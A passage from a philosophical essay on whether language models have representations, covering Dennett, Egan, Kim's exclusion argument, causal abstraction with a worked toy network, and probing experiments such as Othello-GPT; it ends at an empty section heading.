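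Sprevak raises two serious objections to fictionalism, that it still has to explain content and that fictional representations can't explain what cognitive science needs them to explain. The Othello model shows why both are plausible. Researchers can better predict what an edit will do if they treat a pattern as being about D3, but not if they treat it as being about E6. A fictionalist has to say why one story works better, and the answer is likely to resemble an account of content. A fictional state also can't change a real prediction. Egan rejects fictionalism for a similar reason, since fictional objects can't play causal roles and the vehicles in her account do.

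### Why readers put Dennett on both sides

Dennett ordered five positions on belief from most to least realist and placed his own "mild realism" third. Jerry Fodor's "industrial-strength" realism, which holds that beliefs are structures in the head, comes first, and Donald Davidson's more moderate realism comes second. Richard Rorty's view that the pattern exists only in the eyes of beholders is fourth, and Paul Churchland's view that there are no beliefs at all is fifth.

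Realists can welcome Dennett's claim that patterns exist even when nobody notices them, and pragmatists can welcome his conclusion about Ella, that the choice between rival patterns can be up to the observer. Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which measure the same temperature. Dennett thought rival interpretations could differ more deeply than that. Two people might agree about everything a machine will do but think it is running different programs, and so count different outputs as errors. He held that there is no answer as to which program it is really running. If that were true of the Othello model, there could be two equally good accounts of when it gets the board wrong.

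Dennett disagrees with Egan's view that content doesn't causally explain anything. He imagines a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, first in New York and then in Tokyo. What passers-by take the sign to mean is a better predictor of how many come in than its colour or lettering. Dennett says that anyone who finds a predictive pattern like this has found a causal power.

Readers disagree about Dennett partly because of how he has described his own view. Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, recalls that Dennett first called it "instrumentalism", then regretted this as "a tactical error" and said he had always been a sort of realist. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a 1987 passage in which Dennett describes an emerging consensus that strictly speaking there are no beliefs, although talk of them is practically indispensable. Engel,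 in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett* (1995), still classed him as an instrumentalist and found the patterns he appeals to too weak and indeterminate to support realist intuitions about the mind. *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology* (1995) defended him, arguing that there isn't enough reason to adopt the stronger view that beliefs are internal causes of action.

Dennett had also compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and critics objected for opposite reasons. Peter Smith said that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, while Fred Dretske said that they are perfectly real. Dennett replied with the example of "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but it is useless to science. He thought the interesting question was whether an abstract object deserves a place in science,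 and he left it to others to decide whether that made him a realist.

On this view, "the model represents the board" would be correct if treating the model as keeping track of the board captured a real pattern in its moves. A mild realist can accept the sentence before anyone has found an internal state that represents the board, but Egan can't.

### The error theory

On all the views so far, the sentence about the board can be correct in some way. Harding also describes an *error theory*, on which such sentences are mistaken because we can explain a model only as arithmetic or as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and there is nothing true to say at Marr's algorithmic level in between. Harding doesn't hold this view, and finds it compelling that current models do represent linguistic properties.

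The error theory makes a riskier claim than the sufficiency argument. Someone can think the arithmetic is enough whatever researchers find inside a model, but an error theorist predicts that researchers will find no organisation that warrants a simpler description. For example, probes might succeed on one set of games and fail on another, or edits might disrupt the model's predictions in ways unrelated to the board.

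It also rules out more than representation. The nine-weight layer has an algorithm, though none of its states stands for the rule it follows. A sceptic could accept that a language model has many such algorithms and deny only that their states have content. That position is close to Egan's, except that she would let researchers keep talking about representations.

### How scientists use the word

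A pragmatist can point out that scientists get by without agreeing on what representation is. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists including Cao, says there may be no single concept of representation that even its own authors would all accept. It distinguishes three levels.

At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. This definition is common in machine learning, and under it a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A Level 1 representation can't be wrong. For example, someone wearing glasses that flip the image may reach left for an object on the right, but their visual states carry as much information about the object as anyone else's.

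Level 2 adds that the information must be useful for the system's goals or be in a format that later stages could use. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before a linear classifier could extract it. Details about the texture of a maze's walls could be easy to extract but useless to a rat looking for food. Level 3 requires that the system actually use the state. A successful probe for the Othello board would support a Level 2 claim, but a Level 3 claim would also need evidence from interventions.

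Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels from worse to better, since each suits different research. That is easy to accept as long as people say which level they mean. A finding at Level 1 can't support a Level 3 conclusion just because both use the word "representation".

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed researchers to find out how they apply the word "representation". They sent 14,338 emails and advertised online, and 736 people completed the survey. The analysis covered the neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers among them. Participants read about fictional experiments that recorded brain activity while someone looked at pictures, such as faces and houses. They then rated their agreement with six descriptions of the brain's response from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three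 descriptions implied content ("representing", "being about" and "identifying"), two were causal ("responding" and "processing"), and one was "carrying information".

A large majority in each field said that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists were asked about a particular brain response, their average answer for "representing" was "neither agree nor disagree". They were more willing to accept the causal descriptions and "carrying information". Their answers about "representing" clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposing camps.

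In three of the four studies, Favela and Machery varied one feature of the experiment to see whether it mattered.

| Feature varied | Effect on willingness to say "representing" |
|---|---|
| A single neuron or a whole brain area | Little difference |
| A response only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists were more willing if the response was only to faces (0.3 standard deviations); no clear effect for neuroscientists (0.1) |
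| A mere correlation, or a role in a wider network | No detectable effect |

The last row is awkward for realists, because most of them count a state as a representation only if the system uses it. In the remaining study, a brain area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject calling this a misrepresentation, and philosophers were less reluctant to do so. Favela and Machery conclude that scientists may not distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke, which indicates fire but can't misrepresent it.

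A reader of Favela and Machery's *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"* suggested another explanation, that scientists may want more evidence before saying that a brain has made a mistake. Favela and Machery accepted that their data can't exclude this. The study also left out computer scientists, so the results don't show how people who study language models use the word "representation".

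Egan and Edouard Machery disagreed about the results in a podcast discussion, *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025). Egan said that neuroscientists have only causes and correlations in mind, and talk about representation to explain successes such as grasping a cup. Machery answered that the same people readily accept causal words but hesitate over "representing", so they can't mean the same thing by both. This seems a good objection to Egan's account of what scientists mean, but it doesn't affect her claim about what does the explaining, which could be true even if every neuroscientist rejected it.

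The neuroscientist John Krakauer would stop using the word "representation" for mere correlations. He observed that researchers rarely say that a muscle sensor involved in a reflex represents the muscle's position, but will use the word for the same kind of finding in the prefrontal cortex. Cao saw no harm in using the word in several senses, as long as nobody treats an explanation of one as an explanation of another.

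### Predicting the effect of an edit

Suppose researchers change the Othello model's activations as if a white disc on D3 had turned black, and the model then predicts moves that are legal only on the altered board. The researchers worked out what to expect by thinking about the board. A realist will ask how they could have used a mere gloss to predict the result of a new experiment.

The pragmatist can answer that the vehicle causes the change in the predicted moves. The edit changes some numbers, and the later layers compute different predictions from them. The researchers needed to know which patterns go with which positions and how the later layers use those patterns, and Egan includes both facts in the theory proper. "This pattern represents the disc on D3" is shorthand for those facts.

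I think this explains the successful prediction, but it narrows the disagreement between the two sides. A realist can say that "representation" just means a state that tracks the board and that the model uses because it tracks the board. The two sides then disagree only about whether those facts determine exactly what the state represents or leave some of that choice to the researcher.

Mace and Roskies argue that Egan can't separate content from theory as cleanly as she does. Neuroscientists find a vehicle by looking for activity that correlates with something they already take to be its content. They then revise both, and may replace a single cell with a population of cells as the vehicle. Probes also start from an assumed content, since researchers must decide to look for black discs before they can train a classifier to detect them. Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*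 that the disc is the variable the state tracks, and that a variable isn't a content. A provisional content may guide the search for a vehicle without being part of the finished theory.

Egan's reply is consistent, but nobody has a finished theory of a large language model. For now, researchers depend on provisional contents to find most of the structures that she counts as real. Mace and Roskies suspect that her position will turn into either Cao's pragmatism or full realism. Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, similarly doubts that there is a stable alternative to explaining content naturalistically, abandoning it, or accepting some form of dualism.

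### What difference it makes to a researcher

Realists and pragmatists can train the same probes, make the same edits and expect the same results. Both also have reason to test rival descriptions. For example, different orders of moves in Othello can lead to the same position, so researchers can compare the activations when the boards match but the histories differ. If the relevant pattern stays the same, it tracks the board rather than the list of moves.

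If two descriptions of what a model represents passed every available test, a realist would have a reason to keep looking for whatever determines the content, perhaps in the model's training. A pragmatist could choose the more useful description and stop there.

Pragmatists also have a particular reason to report the probe, the inputs and the purpose with the label, since a label that suits one purpose may mislead in another. Suppose a probe labelled "true" actually follows what most people believe. It would work well on statements about capital cities and badly on popular misconceptions. Realists need to check for this too, but the label's limits are easier to forget once it seems to name something researchers have discovered in the model.

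An error theorist thinks a model has no representations, only arithmetic and the behaviour it produces. On that view, it makes more sense to test the model on many more inputs than to search its layers for a representation of a game board.

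## Whether a higher-level description can state causes

A realist who says that a model wrote "are" because it represented the subject as plural is making a causal claim. A sceptic can answer that multiplications and additions caused the "are", which leaves no causal role for a plural-subject state. Philosophers argued about the same problem in minds and brains long before language models, and their arguments carry over with few changes. With a small neural network, we can also check the answer number by number.

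### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim gave the sceptic's reasoning its best-known form, in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), and later work. Suppose that a thirsty man reaches for a glass. His desire for water depends on the state of his brain, since it couldn't have been different unless something in his brain had been different too. Kim's argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. The state of the man's brain is a sufficient cause of his arm's movement.
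2. His desire is not the same thing as that brain state.
3. An event doesn't have two separate sufficient causes at once, except by coincidence, like the burning grease and lightning in Yetman's example.
4. Reaching for a glass isn't a coincidence of that kind.

It follows that the desire doesn't cause the movement. To apply the argument to a language model, we replace the brain state with the activations in a middle layer, the desire with the state of representing a plural subject, and the movement with the word "are". The conclusion of the sufficiency argument was only that nobody needs to posit representations. The exclusion argument, if it works, supports the stronger conclusion that a representation would cause nothing even if the model had one.

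Kim himself thought that desires have effects. He aimed the argument at philosophers who accept that the mind depends on the brain but insist that the two are distinct, and he avoided its conclusion by rejecting the second premise. If wanting water just means being in some state with a certain causal role, then this man's desire is whichever brain state has that role in him. A realist about language models can likewise say that the plural-subject state is a particular set of activations. The state is then a cause, but the activations after "keys" may differ from those after "senators", and activations may differ even more between two models. Kim's solution therefore yields many causes, while the realist wanted a single one that covers all the cases.

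The sceptic has a problem too, because the same reasoning would make the voltages, rather than the multiplications, the real causes. Critics had warned Kim that his argument would leave causal power only at the lowest level of physics. He answered that a ten-kilogram table can do things that none of its molecules can, so the properties of a whole don't compete with those of its parts. But a multiplication isn't a whole with voltages as its parts. Different voltages can carry out the same multiplication, much as different brain states could amount to the same desire. So if the brain state excludes the desire as a cause, the voltages exclude the multiplication too.

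### Causes as difference-makers

Kim's third premise seems obvious if causing something is like pushing it, because one sufficient push makes a second unnecessary. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) starts instead from the idea that people want causal knowledge so they can know what would happen if they changed something. On this view, called interventionism, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y in some circumstances. The intervention may affect Y only through X. A barometer's reading can predict a storm well but doesn't cause it, because turning the needle by hand wouldn't bring on a storm.

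Under this definition, causes at different levels can coexist. Turning up a thermostat warms the room, and so would moving the charges in its circuit in the right way. In a language model, the plural-subject state is a cause of the verb if changing that state would change the verb, and an experiment can test this.

A sceptic may object that the experiment isn't a fair test. Researchers testing whether coffee causes heart disease hold smoking constant, because coffee drinkers may also smoke more. By the same logic, we should hold every activation constant and change only whether the model represents the subject as plural, and then the verb would stay the same. Woodward replied that this experiment is impossible, so it can't count against the higher-level cause. People can drink coffee without smoking, but a state that depends on the activations can't change while they all stay the same. Similarly,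 we don't conclude that the temperature of a gas has no effects just because we can't raise it while keeping the speed of every molecule constant.

Michael Baumgartner pointed out in 2009 a problem with Woodward's definition of an intervention. Every change to a desire also changes the brain, and the brain moves the arm. If that counts as a route that bypasses the desire, nobody can intervene on a desire, and interventionism leads back to Kim's conclusion. Woodward amended the definition so that a change in whatever a variable depends on counts as part of the intervention on that variable. A critic who thinks that only the lowest level really produces anything can rightly object that this assumes the point at issue. But without the amendment, temperature and pressure couldn't be causes either, and few sciences would have any causes to study.

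### Red and scarlet

Interventionism allows for causes at both levels but gives no reason to cite the higher one. Stephen Yablo's 1992 paper "Mental Causation" offers a reason, using the example of a pigeon trained to peck only at red things. The pigeon sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. By Kim's reasoning, the triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, so its being red was not a cause. But the cause seems to be that the triangle was red, not that it was scarlet, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one.

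Yablo proposed that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning that it should be specific enough to bring about the effect but leave out details that make no difference. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one. "Coloured" is too general to be the cause, because the pigeon ignores green, and "scarlet" is too specific, because any red would do. He thought that mental states are related to brain states much as red is to scarlet, and an object's being scarlet doesn't stop its redness from being a cause. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) apply the example to neural networks in *Causal Abstraction*. They say that naming the exact shade as the cause is misleading because it suggests that the bird wouldn't have pecked at another shade of red.

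Laura Franklin-Hall argued in 2016 that interventionism alone gives no reason to prefer the coarser description. A list of every shade and the pigeon's response to it also correctly describes what would happen in every case. The low-level account of a language model is like that list, so proportionality can't show that the account contains any error. But the list doesn't support the exclusion argument, because it shows that replacing red with green stops the pecking, and for an interventionist that is enough to make redness a cause.

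### A network small enough to check

Geiger, Harding and Icard analyze a network in which we can compare the two levels exactly. It performs a task that psychologists use to test abstract thinking. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether they match, which they do if the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both. For example, two circles match two squares, and a circle with a square matches a star with a cross. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can do this with some help from symbols, but pigeons have not managed it.

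The obvious procedure is a small circuit. It has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1, and three further variables:

- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

The network contains nothing but matrix multiplications and ReLUs. It takes four numbers x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) and computes

h = ReLU(xW₁), g = ReLU(hW₂), y = ReLU(gW₃)

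with these weights:

```
       1  -1   0   0           1  -1   1   0            1
W₁ =  -1   1   0   0    W₂ =   1  -1   1   0    W₃ =    1
       0   0   1  -1          -1   1   0   1          -0.99
       0   0  -1   1          -1   1   0   1          -0.99
```

Multiplying out the first step gives

h = (ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃)).

At most one of the first two entries is positive, and their sum is the gap between x₁ and x₂. Call this gap a, and call the gap between x₃ and x₄ b. The remaining steps are then

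g = (ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a, b)

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b).

An output of 0 means that the pairs match, and a positive output means that they don't. With inputs of 0 and 1, three runs look like this:

| Input x | h | g | y | Network's answer | Circuit (B₁, B₂, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | match | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | no match | 0, 1, 0 |
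| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | match | 0, 0, 1 |

Some copies of the paper lack the minus signs in W₃, which affect the network's answer. In the third run, the sum before the last ReLU is −1.98, which the ReLU turns into 0. With 0.99 in place of −0.99, the output would be 1.98, and the network would wrongly answer that two different pairs don't match. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' output formula for the larger network from which the example comes also subtracts these terms.

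So far, the circuit has only predicted the network's answers, and many other procedures would have predicted the same ones. To test whether it also describes what happens between the input and the answer, we can copy activations from one run into another. Geiger, Harding and Icard call this an *interchange intervention*, and other researchers call it activation patching.

In the run on (1, 0, 1, 0), the two entries in each pair differ and the answer is "match". We then replace the first two entries of h, which are (1, 0), with their values from the run on (1, 1, 1, 1), which are (0, 0). In the circuit, this corresponds to changing B₁ from 0 to 1 while B₂ stays at 0, so C should fall to 0. In the network, h becomes (0, 0, 1, 0), g becomes (0, 1, 0, 1), and y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The answer changes to "no match", as expected from the circuit, although the input is still (1, 0, 1, 0).

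If the replacement values instead come from a run on (0, 1, 1, 1), the first two entries of h change from (1, 0) to (0, 1). But the two inputs in the first pair differ from each other in both runs, so B₁ stays at 0 and the circuit predicts no change. The network's new h is (0, 1, 1, 0), which gives g = (0, 0, 1, 1) and y = 0 as before. This matches the pigeon case, with "the first two entries were (1, 0)" in the role of "scarlet" and "the inputs in the first pair differed" in the role of "red".

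We can prove from the weights that the circuit is right about every transplant of this kind, without trying each one. With inputs of 0 and 1, the first two entries of h always sum to 0 or 1, whichever run they come from, and so do the last two. If both sums are 0 or both are 1, y is 0. If only one of them is 1, y is 0.01.

The proof covers only values that some run of the network produces. A researcher could overwrite the first two entries with (300, 0) while the last two are (1, 0). According to the circuit, both pairs would count as different and the result would be a match, but y would be 299 − 0.99 × 301 = 1.01, which means no match. Anyone who claims that a network follows a circuit therefore needs to state which interventions the claim covers.

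### Causal abstraction

The theory behind this comparison, *causal abstraction*, treats both the network and the circuit as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of others. The network L has thirteen variables and the circuit H has seven.

To compare them, we need two translations. One of them, τ (tau), turns a complete state of the network into a state of the circuit. The other, ω (omega), turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the circuit. The two models agree if, for every intervention i in the range we are considering,

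τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where Lᵢ is the network after the intervention and Run gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished. In words, we can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention first and run the circuit, and we must get the same answer either way. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes this as two causal processes that "unfold in the same way, under any intervention".

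Causal abstraction in its basic form also requires that each variable of the circuit have its own group of variables in the network, with no overlap. In the example, the translation is:

| Circuit variable | Network variables | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ to A₄ | x₁ to x₄ | the same number |
| B₁ | h₁ and h₂ | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| B₂ | h₃ and h₄ | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
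| C | y | 1 if y is 0 or less, otherwise 0 |

The four entries of g don't correspond to anything in the circuit. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any translation of this sort consists of three operations: ignoring some variables, grouping others, and merging values we don't need to distinguish. They connect merging values with Yablo's point about red and scarlet. Here the translation merges (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "different".

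A description can match a model's outputs on every input and still fail the test. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) similarly distinguishes an explanation that only reproduces a model's outputs from one whose intermediate steps match the model's own. For example, the nine-weight layer that outputs the larger of two numbers can be described as "decide which number is larger, then output that number" or as "start from the first number and add any excess of the second". Both descriptions give the correct output for every pair of inputs, but their intermediate steps differ.

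We can distinguish the two descriptions by transplanting a value from one run of the layer into another. When the layer runs on 3 and 5, the term for the excess is 2. When it runs on 1 and 10, the term is 9. If we copy the 9 into the first run, the layer outputs 3 + 9 = 12. Under the first description, the term carries the decision about which number is larger. The second number is larger in both runs, so the output should still be 5. Under the second description, the term carries the excess, which is now 9, so the output should be 12. The result matches only the second description, so the test rules out the first, which ordinary use of the layer would never have shown to be wrong.

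Trained networks rarely match a simple circuit perfectly, so researchers often report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of transplants after which the network and the circuit give the same output. A high figure can still mislead. Suppose that W₃ really did contain 0.99 in place of −0.99. The network would then give the wrong answer only when both pairs were different, which happens in a quarter of transplants between randomly chosen inputs. It would score 75 per cent while computing something else, namely whether both pairs were the same.

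### A trained network and its rotation

Someone chose the weights of the network in the example so that it would match the circuit. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also report on a network that learned the same task by ordinary training. The objects are now triangles, squares and pentagons, and the network receives each as two arbitrary numbers. In *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the published version of their paper, a triangle is (0.682, 0.333) and a square is (−0.812, 0.456).

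Researchers couldn't tell from the trained weights whether the network used the circuit. They also tested groups of individual activations, but no grouping made the circuit a causal abstraction of the network. They found the circuit when they rotated the space of activations in a hidden layer.

A smaller case from the same paper shows what a rotation does. A network receives two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and has to output 1 only if both are 1. Its two hidden activations are

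u = 0.94p + 0.34q and v = −0.34p + 0.94q.

These are the coordinates of the point (p, q) on axes tilted by 20 degrees. The network then outputs 1 if 1.28u + 0.60v equals 2, apart from rounding. That sum is p + q, so the network always answers correctly.

Suppose we want to change p from 0 to 1 in a run where q is 1, which should change the output to 1. In this run, (u, v) is (0.34, 0.94). In a second run, with p = 1 and q = 0, it is (0.94, −0.34). Copying u from the second run into the first gives (0.94, 0.94), and the network's sum is about 1.77, so the output stays at 0. Copying v instead gives a sum of about 0.23. Neither swap changes p alone, because u and v each mix p and q. If we first rotate the original activations back by 20 degrees, we recover (0, 1). Replacing the 0 with 1 and rotating forward again gives (1.28, 0.60). The sum is now 2 and the output is 1.

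In a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Researchers find it with *distributed alignment search*, which keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation until transplants in the rotated space have the effects the circuit predicts. Bau Lab's *Distributed Alignment Search* explains that a good rotation moves everything about one variable of the circuit into a few coordinates, which researchers can swap without disturbing the rest. For the task with two pairs, one set of coordinates corresponds to B₁ and another to B₂.

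The search may impose the circuit on the network rather than find it there, because it aims to match a circuit that the researchers chose. A rotation limits this risk. It only changes the axes along which we describe activations that the network has already computed, so it can't itself compute whether two objects are the same. The risk grows with more flexible translations. If there were no limits on the translation, any algorithm for a task would fit almost any network that performs it, according to a theorem that Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss. A match is therefore more convincing if the translation is simple and the transplants also work on inputs not used in the search.

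### Causes without content

The run on (1, 0, 1, 1) outputs 0.01 and not 0. We can explain this by the first two entries of h being (1, 0), or by the two numbers in the first pair being different and those in the second being the same. An interventionist can accept both explanations, because replacing (1, 0) with (0, 0) in h changes the output and also changes whether the first pair counts as different.

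The exclusion argument assumes two separate causes, but whether two numbers are equal isn't separate from the numbers themselves. A description of the circuit can therefore state causes of the network's output without implying that the arithmetic is incomplete or that anything acts in addition to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar view of mechanisms in general, saying that lower-level mechanisms needn't be more real than higher-level ones and that which level matters depends mostly on what researchers want to do. Someone who thinks causation requires a kind of production found only at the lowest level can still deny that the circuit's variables are causes. But they must then deny that the multiplications are causes too, as applying Kim's argument to voltages shows.

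None of this shows that models have representations, as the realist claims, because a variable can be a cause without representing anything. In the circuit, when the inputs are 0s and 1s, B₁ is 1 exactly when the first pair contains an even number of 1s, and C is 1 exactly when all four inputs together do. We could therefore describe the circuit as checking for an even number of 1s instead of for sameness, and every transplant would give the same result, so the causal structure doesn't determine which of the two B₁ represents.

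Other inputs can favour one reading. If the input is (5, 3, 1, 1), the network outputs 0.02, for no match, because 5 and 3 are different. A device that checked whether each pair had an even total would treat both pairs alike. This supports "same" over "even" as a description of what the network does, but it matters only if the network's behaviour outside its usual inputs helps determine what its states represent. Even then, a sceptic can reply that "the two numbers are equal" is only mathematics.

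Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest how B₂ might have content. Suppose the inputs already have contents, with A₃ and A₄ standing for the expressions on two faces. B₂ then carries information about whether the expressions are the same, and the circuit uses that information to get its answer. B₂ can also be wrong, for example if it is 0 when both faces are smiling. By Harding's criteria, B₂ represents that the two faces have the same expression, and the activations that correspond to it in a network would inherit this content.

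The proposal has difficulty accounting for mistakes. If a trained network matched the circuit except for one pair of different faces, which it treated as the same, we would naturally say that it misrepresents those faces. But we could also write a second circuit with this exception built in. The network would match that circuit perfectly, so by that standard it would have made no mistake. To call the case an error, we have to prefer the simpler circuit even though it is less accurate. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention two possible grounds for doing so: simpler algorithms may predict behaviour in new cases better, and a larger system may treat the wrong answer as something to correct. Either might be a good reason, but neither follows from the match between interventions.

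The proposal also takes the contents of the inputs for granted. This is easy to accept for a child looking at faces, but a language model's inputs are tokens, so the proposal leaves open whether any of the model's states are about more than text.

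## What experiments have found inside models

Realists expect researchers to find states inside a language model that track things and affect its output because they track them. Many sceptics expect only a huge store of text patterns and a way of finding the nearest match. The first experiments, from 2022 to 2024, mostly used small models or simple tasks. Since 2025 researchers have also traced computations in a commercial model and tested for states that resemble beliefs.

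### What a look-up table would do

Yetman points out that a look-up table, which only retrieves stored answers, could reproduce any finite function that a system might compute by using representations. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block used such imaginary tables around 1980 to question whether a machine that converses well must understand anything. Some critics describe real language models in similar terms. Yetman quotes Dentella and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that the models "do not go beyond reproducing input patterns".

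No large model can be an exact lookup table. Muse Glimmer's vocabulary allows about 10⁵³ texts of only ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but even the sensible ones probably outnumber the model's weights. The hypothesis therefore requires approximate matching, in which the model treats a new input like the most similar stored inputs. Even if such matching involves representing features such as pairs of letters, as Yetman holds, that falls far short of representing a board or a city.

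If a model works by approximate matching, its accuracy should fall as inputs become less like its training text. It should also have no single state that tracks a fact the text never states, such as who owns a particular disc in a board game. Researchers would then find nothing they could edit to change the output consistently across many inputs.

Models memorise some text, and the dispute is about whether they do anything else. Yetman cites evidence that larger models memorise more, and that models are most likely to memorise passages that occur often.

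### A board behind the moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model, Othello-GPT, received one token per move, such as F5 or D6. Its training data included neither the rules nor any indication that the tokens stood for squares on a grid.

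The model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction was legal 99.99 per cent of the time on new games. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the copy's predictions were still legal 99.98 per cent of the time. Yetman says the test games came from the full tree. If a quarter of them opened with C5 and every error fell in that quarter, the copy's predictions in those games were legal more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

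Approximate matching might explain part of this result. Li and colleagues note that different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so some of the test positions may have occurred in training through other sequences. But the model receives only the moves, so to treat two different lists as the same case, it would need some way of registering that they lead to the same position, which is close to what the realist says it has.

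Li and colleagues next trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong. Probes with an extra layer got 1.7 per cent wrong. This result shows little on its own because, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, a powerful probe could itself compute the board from the moves.

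Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the model's activations until the probe's output showed a different colour on one square, let the model continue, and compared its most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted as errors both the illegal moves among its top predictions and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 cases the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could produce the altered board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This last result is hard to explain if the model is a look-up table, since no stored game contains an impossible board.

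*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The model's activations mark discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no fixed weighted sum of the activations can pick out black discs on every turn. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 per cent with black and white.

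The new labels also made editing easier. Adding a single vector at each layer was enough to change a disc's owner, with an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, or to remove the disc, with an average of 0.02. A probe that only computes a weighted sum is too simple to apply the rules of Othello, which weakens the worry about clever probes. The change of labels also shows how easily researchers can start with a wrong assumption about what a model represents.

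The board representation doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. The model must have another way of finding moves late in the game, perhaps a simpler one that works when few squares are empty. But editing the board representation still changed the model's predictions at that stage.

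Goldstein and Levinstein also cite evidence from 2024 that the model relies partly on a collection of heuristics. Roughly, one is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. This rule is wrong in some positions, and later layers have to correct the errors.

The model uses some of its many local rules to work out who owns each disc, and later layers use the answer. This is a reason to doubt the sceptical conclusion that the model contains only local rules and no board. The model also has few alternatives to using such rules, because it can't replay a sixty-move game one move at a time in eight layers.

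I think anyone who accepts these numbers should accept that Othello-GPT has states that track the board and affect its moves because they track it. By Harding's and Yetman's criteria, those states are representations. A sceptic can still reject the criteria, or treat "the board" as a gloss, as Egan would. A sceptic can also reply that a small network trained on one game is weak evidence about ChatGPT. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar in allowing some strings of moves and forbidding others, so tracking the board may not amount to modelling a physical world.

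### Colours and cities

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested GPT-3, a full-sized language model of the time that had learned only from text. They gave it 63 examples, each pairing a colour's name with its RGB code, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. Apart from six basic colours, all the examples came from one region of the colour space, such as shades of red. GPT-3 then had to name colours from other regions, such as navy blue.

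Patel and Pavlick asked GPT-3 to name colours from their RGB codes, and one of its three answers was correct 34 per cent of the time. The model might have memorised colour charts from the web, so they rotated the whole colour space, which gave colours new codes but preserved the distances between them. Accuracy was then 36 per cent. It fell to 13 per cent when they assigned names to codes at random, which destroyed those relations. The largest GPT-2 model scored 19, 18 and 16 per cent on the same tests, so the relations between colours made little difference to its answers.

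The scoring rejected "wine" for "dark red" but accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red". That leniency may be why random names still produced 13 per cent.

A memorised chart can't explain why false codes worked as well as true ones, and Yetman considers such results strong evidence against a look-up table. But about two-thirds of the answers were wrong, and Patel and Pavlick studied only GPT-3's answers, not its activations. A sceptic can accept these results and still argue that the statistics of colour words preserve some relations between colours, and that the examples let the model apply those relations to the codes.

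In a 2024 study that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2, a family of Meta models, to predict the locations of places and the dates of events. The predicted locations closely matched real geography, and the same probes worked for both cities and landmarks. So the activations carry information about where cities are. A sceptic can still say that this information is a by-product that the models don't use, since texts about neighbouring places share many words.

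### Adding on a circle

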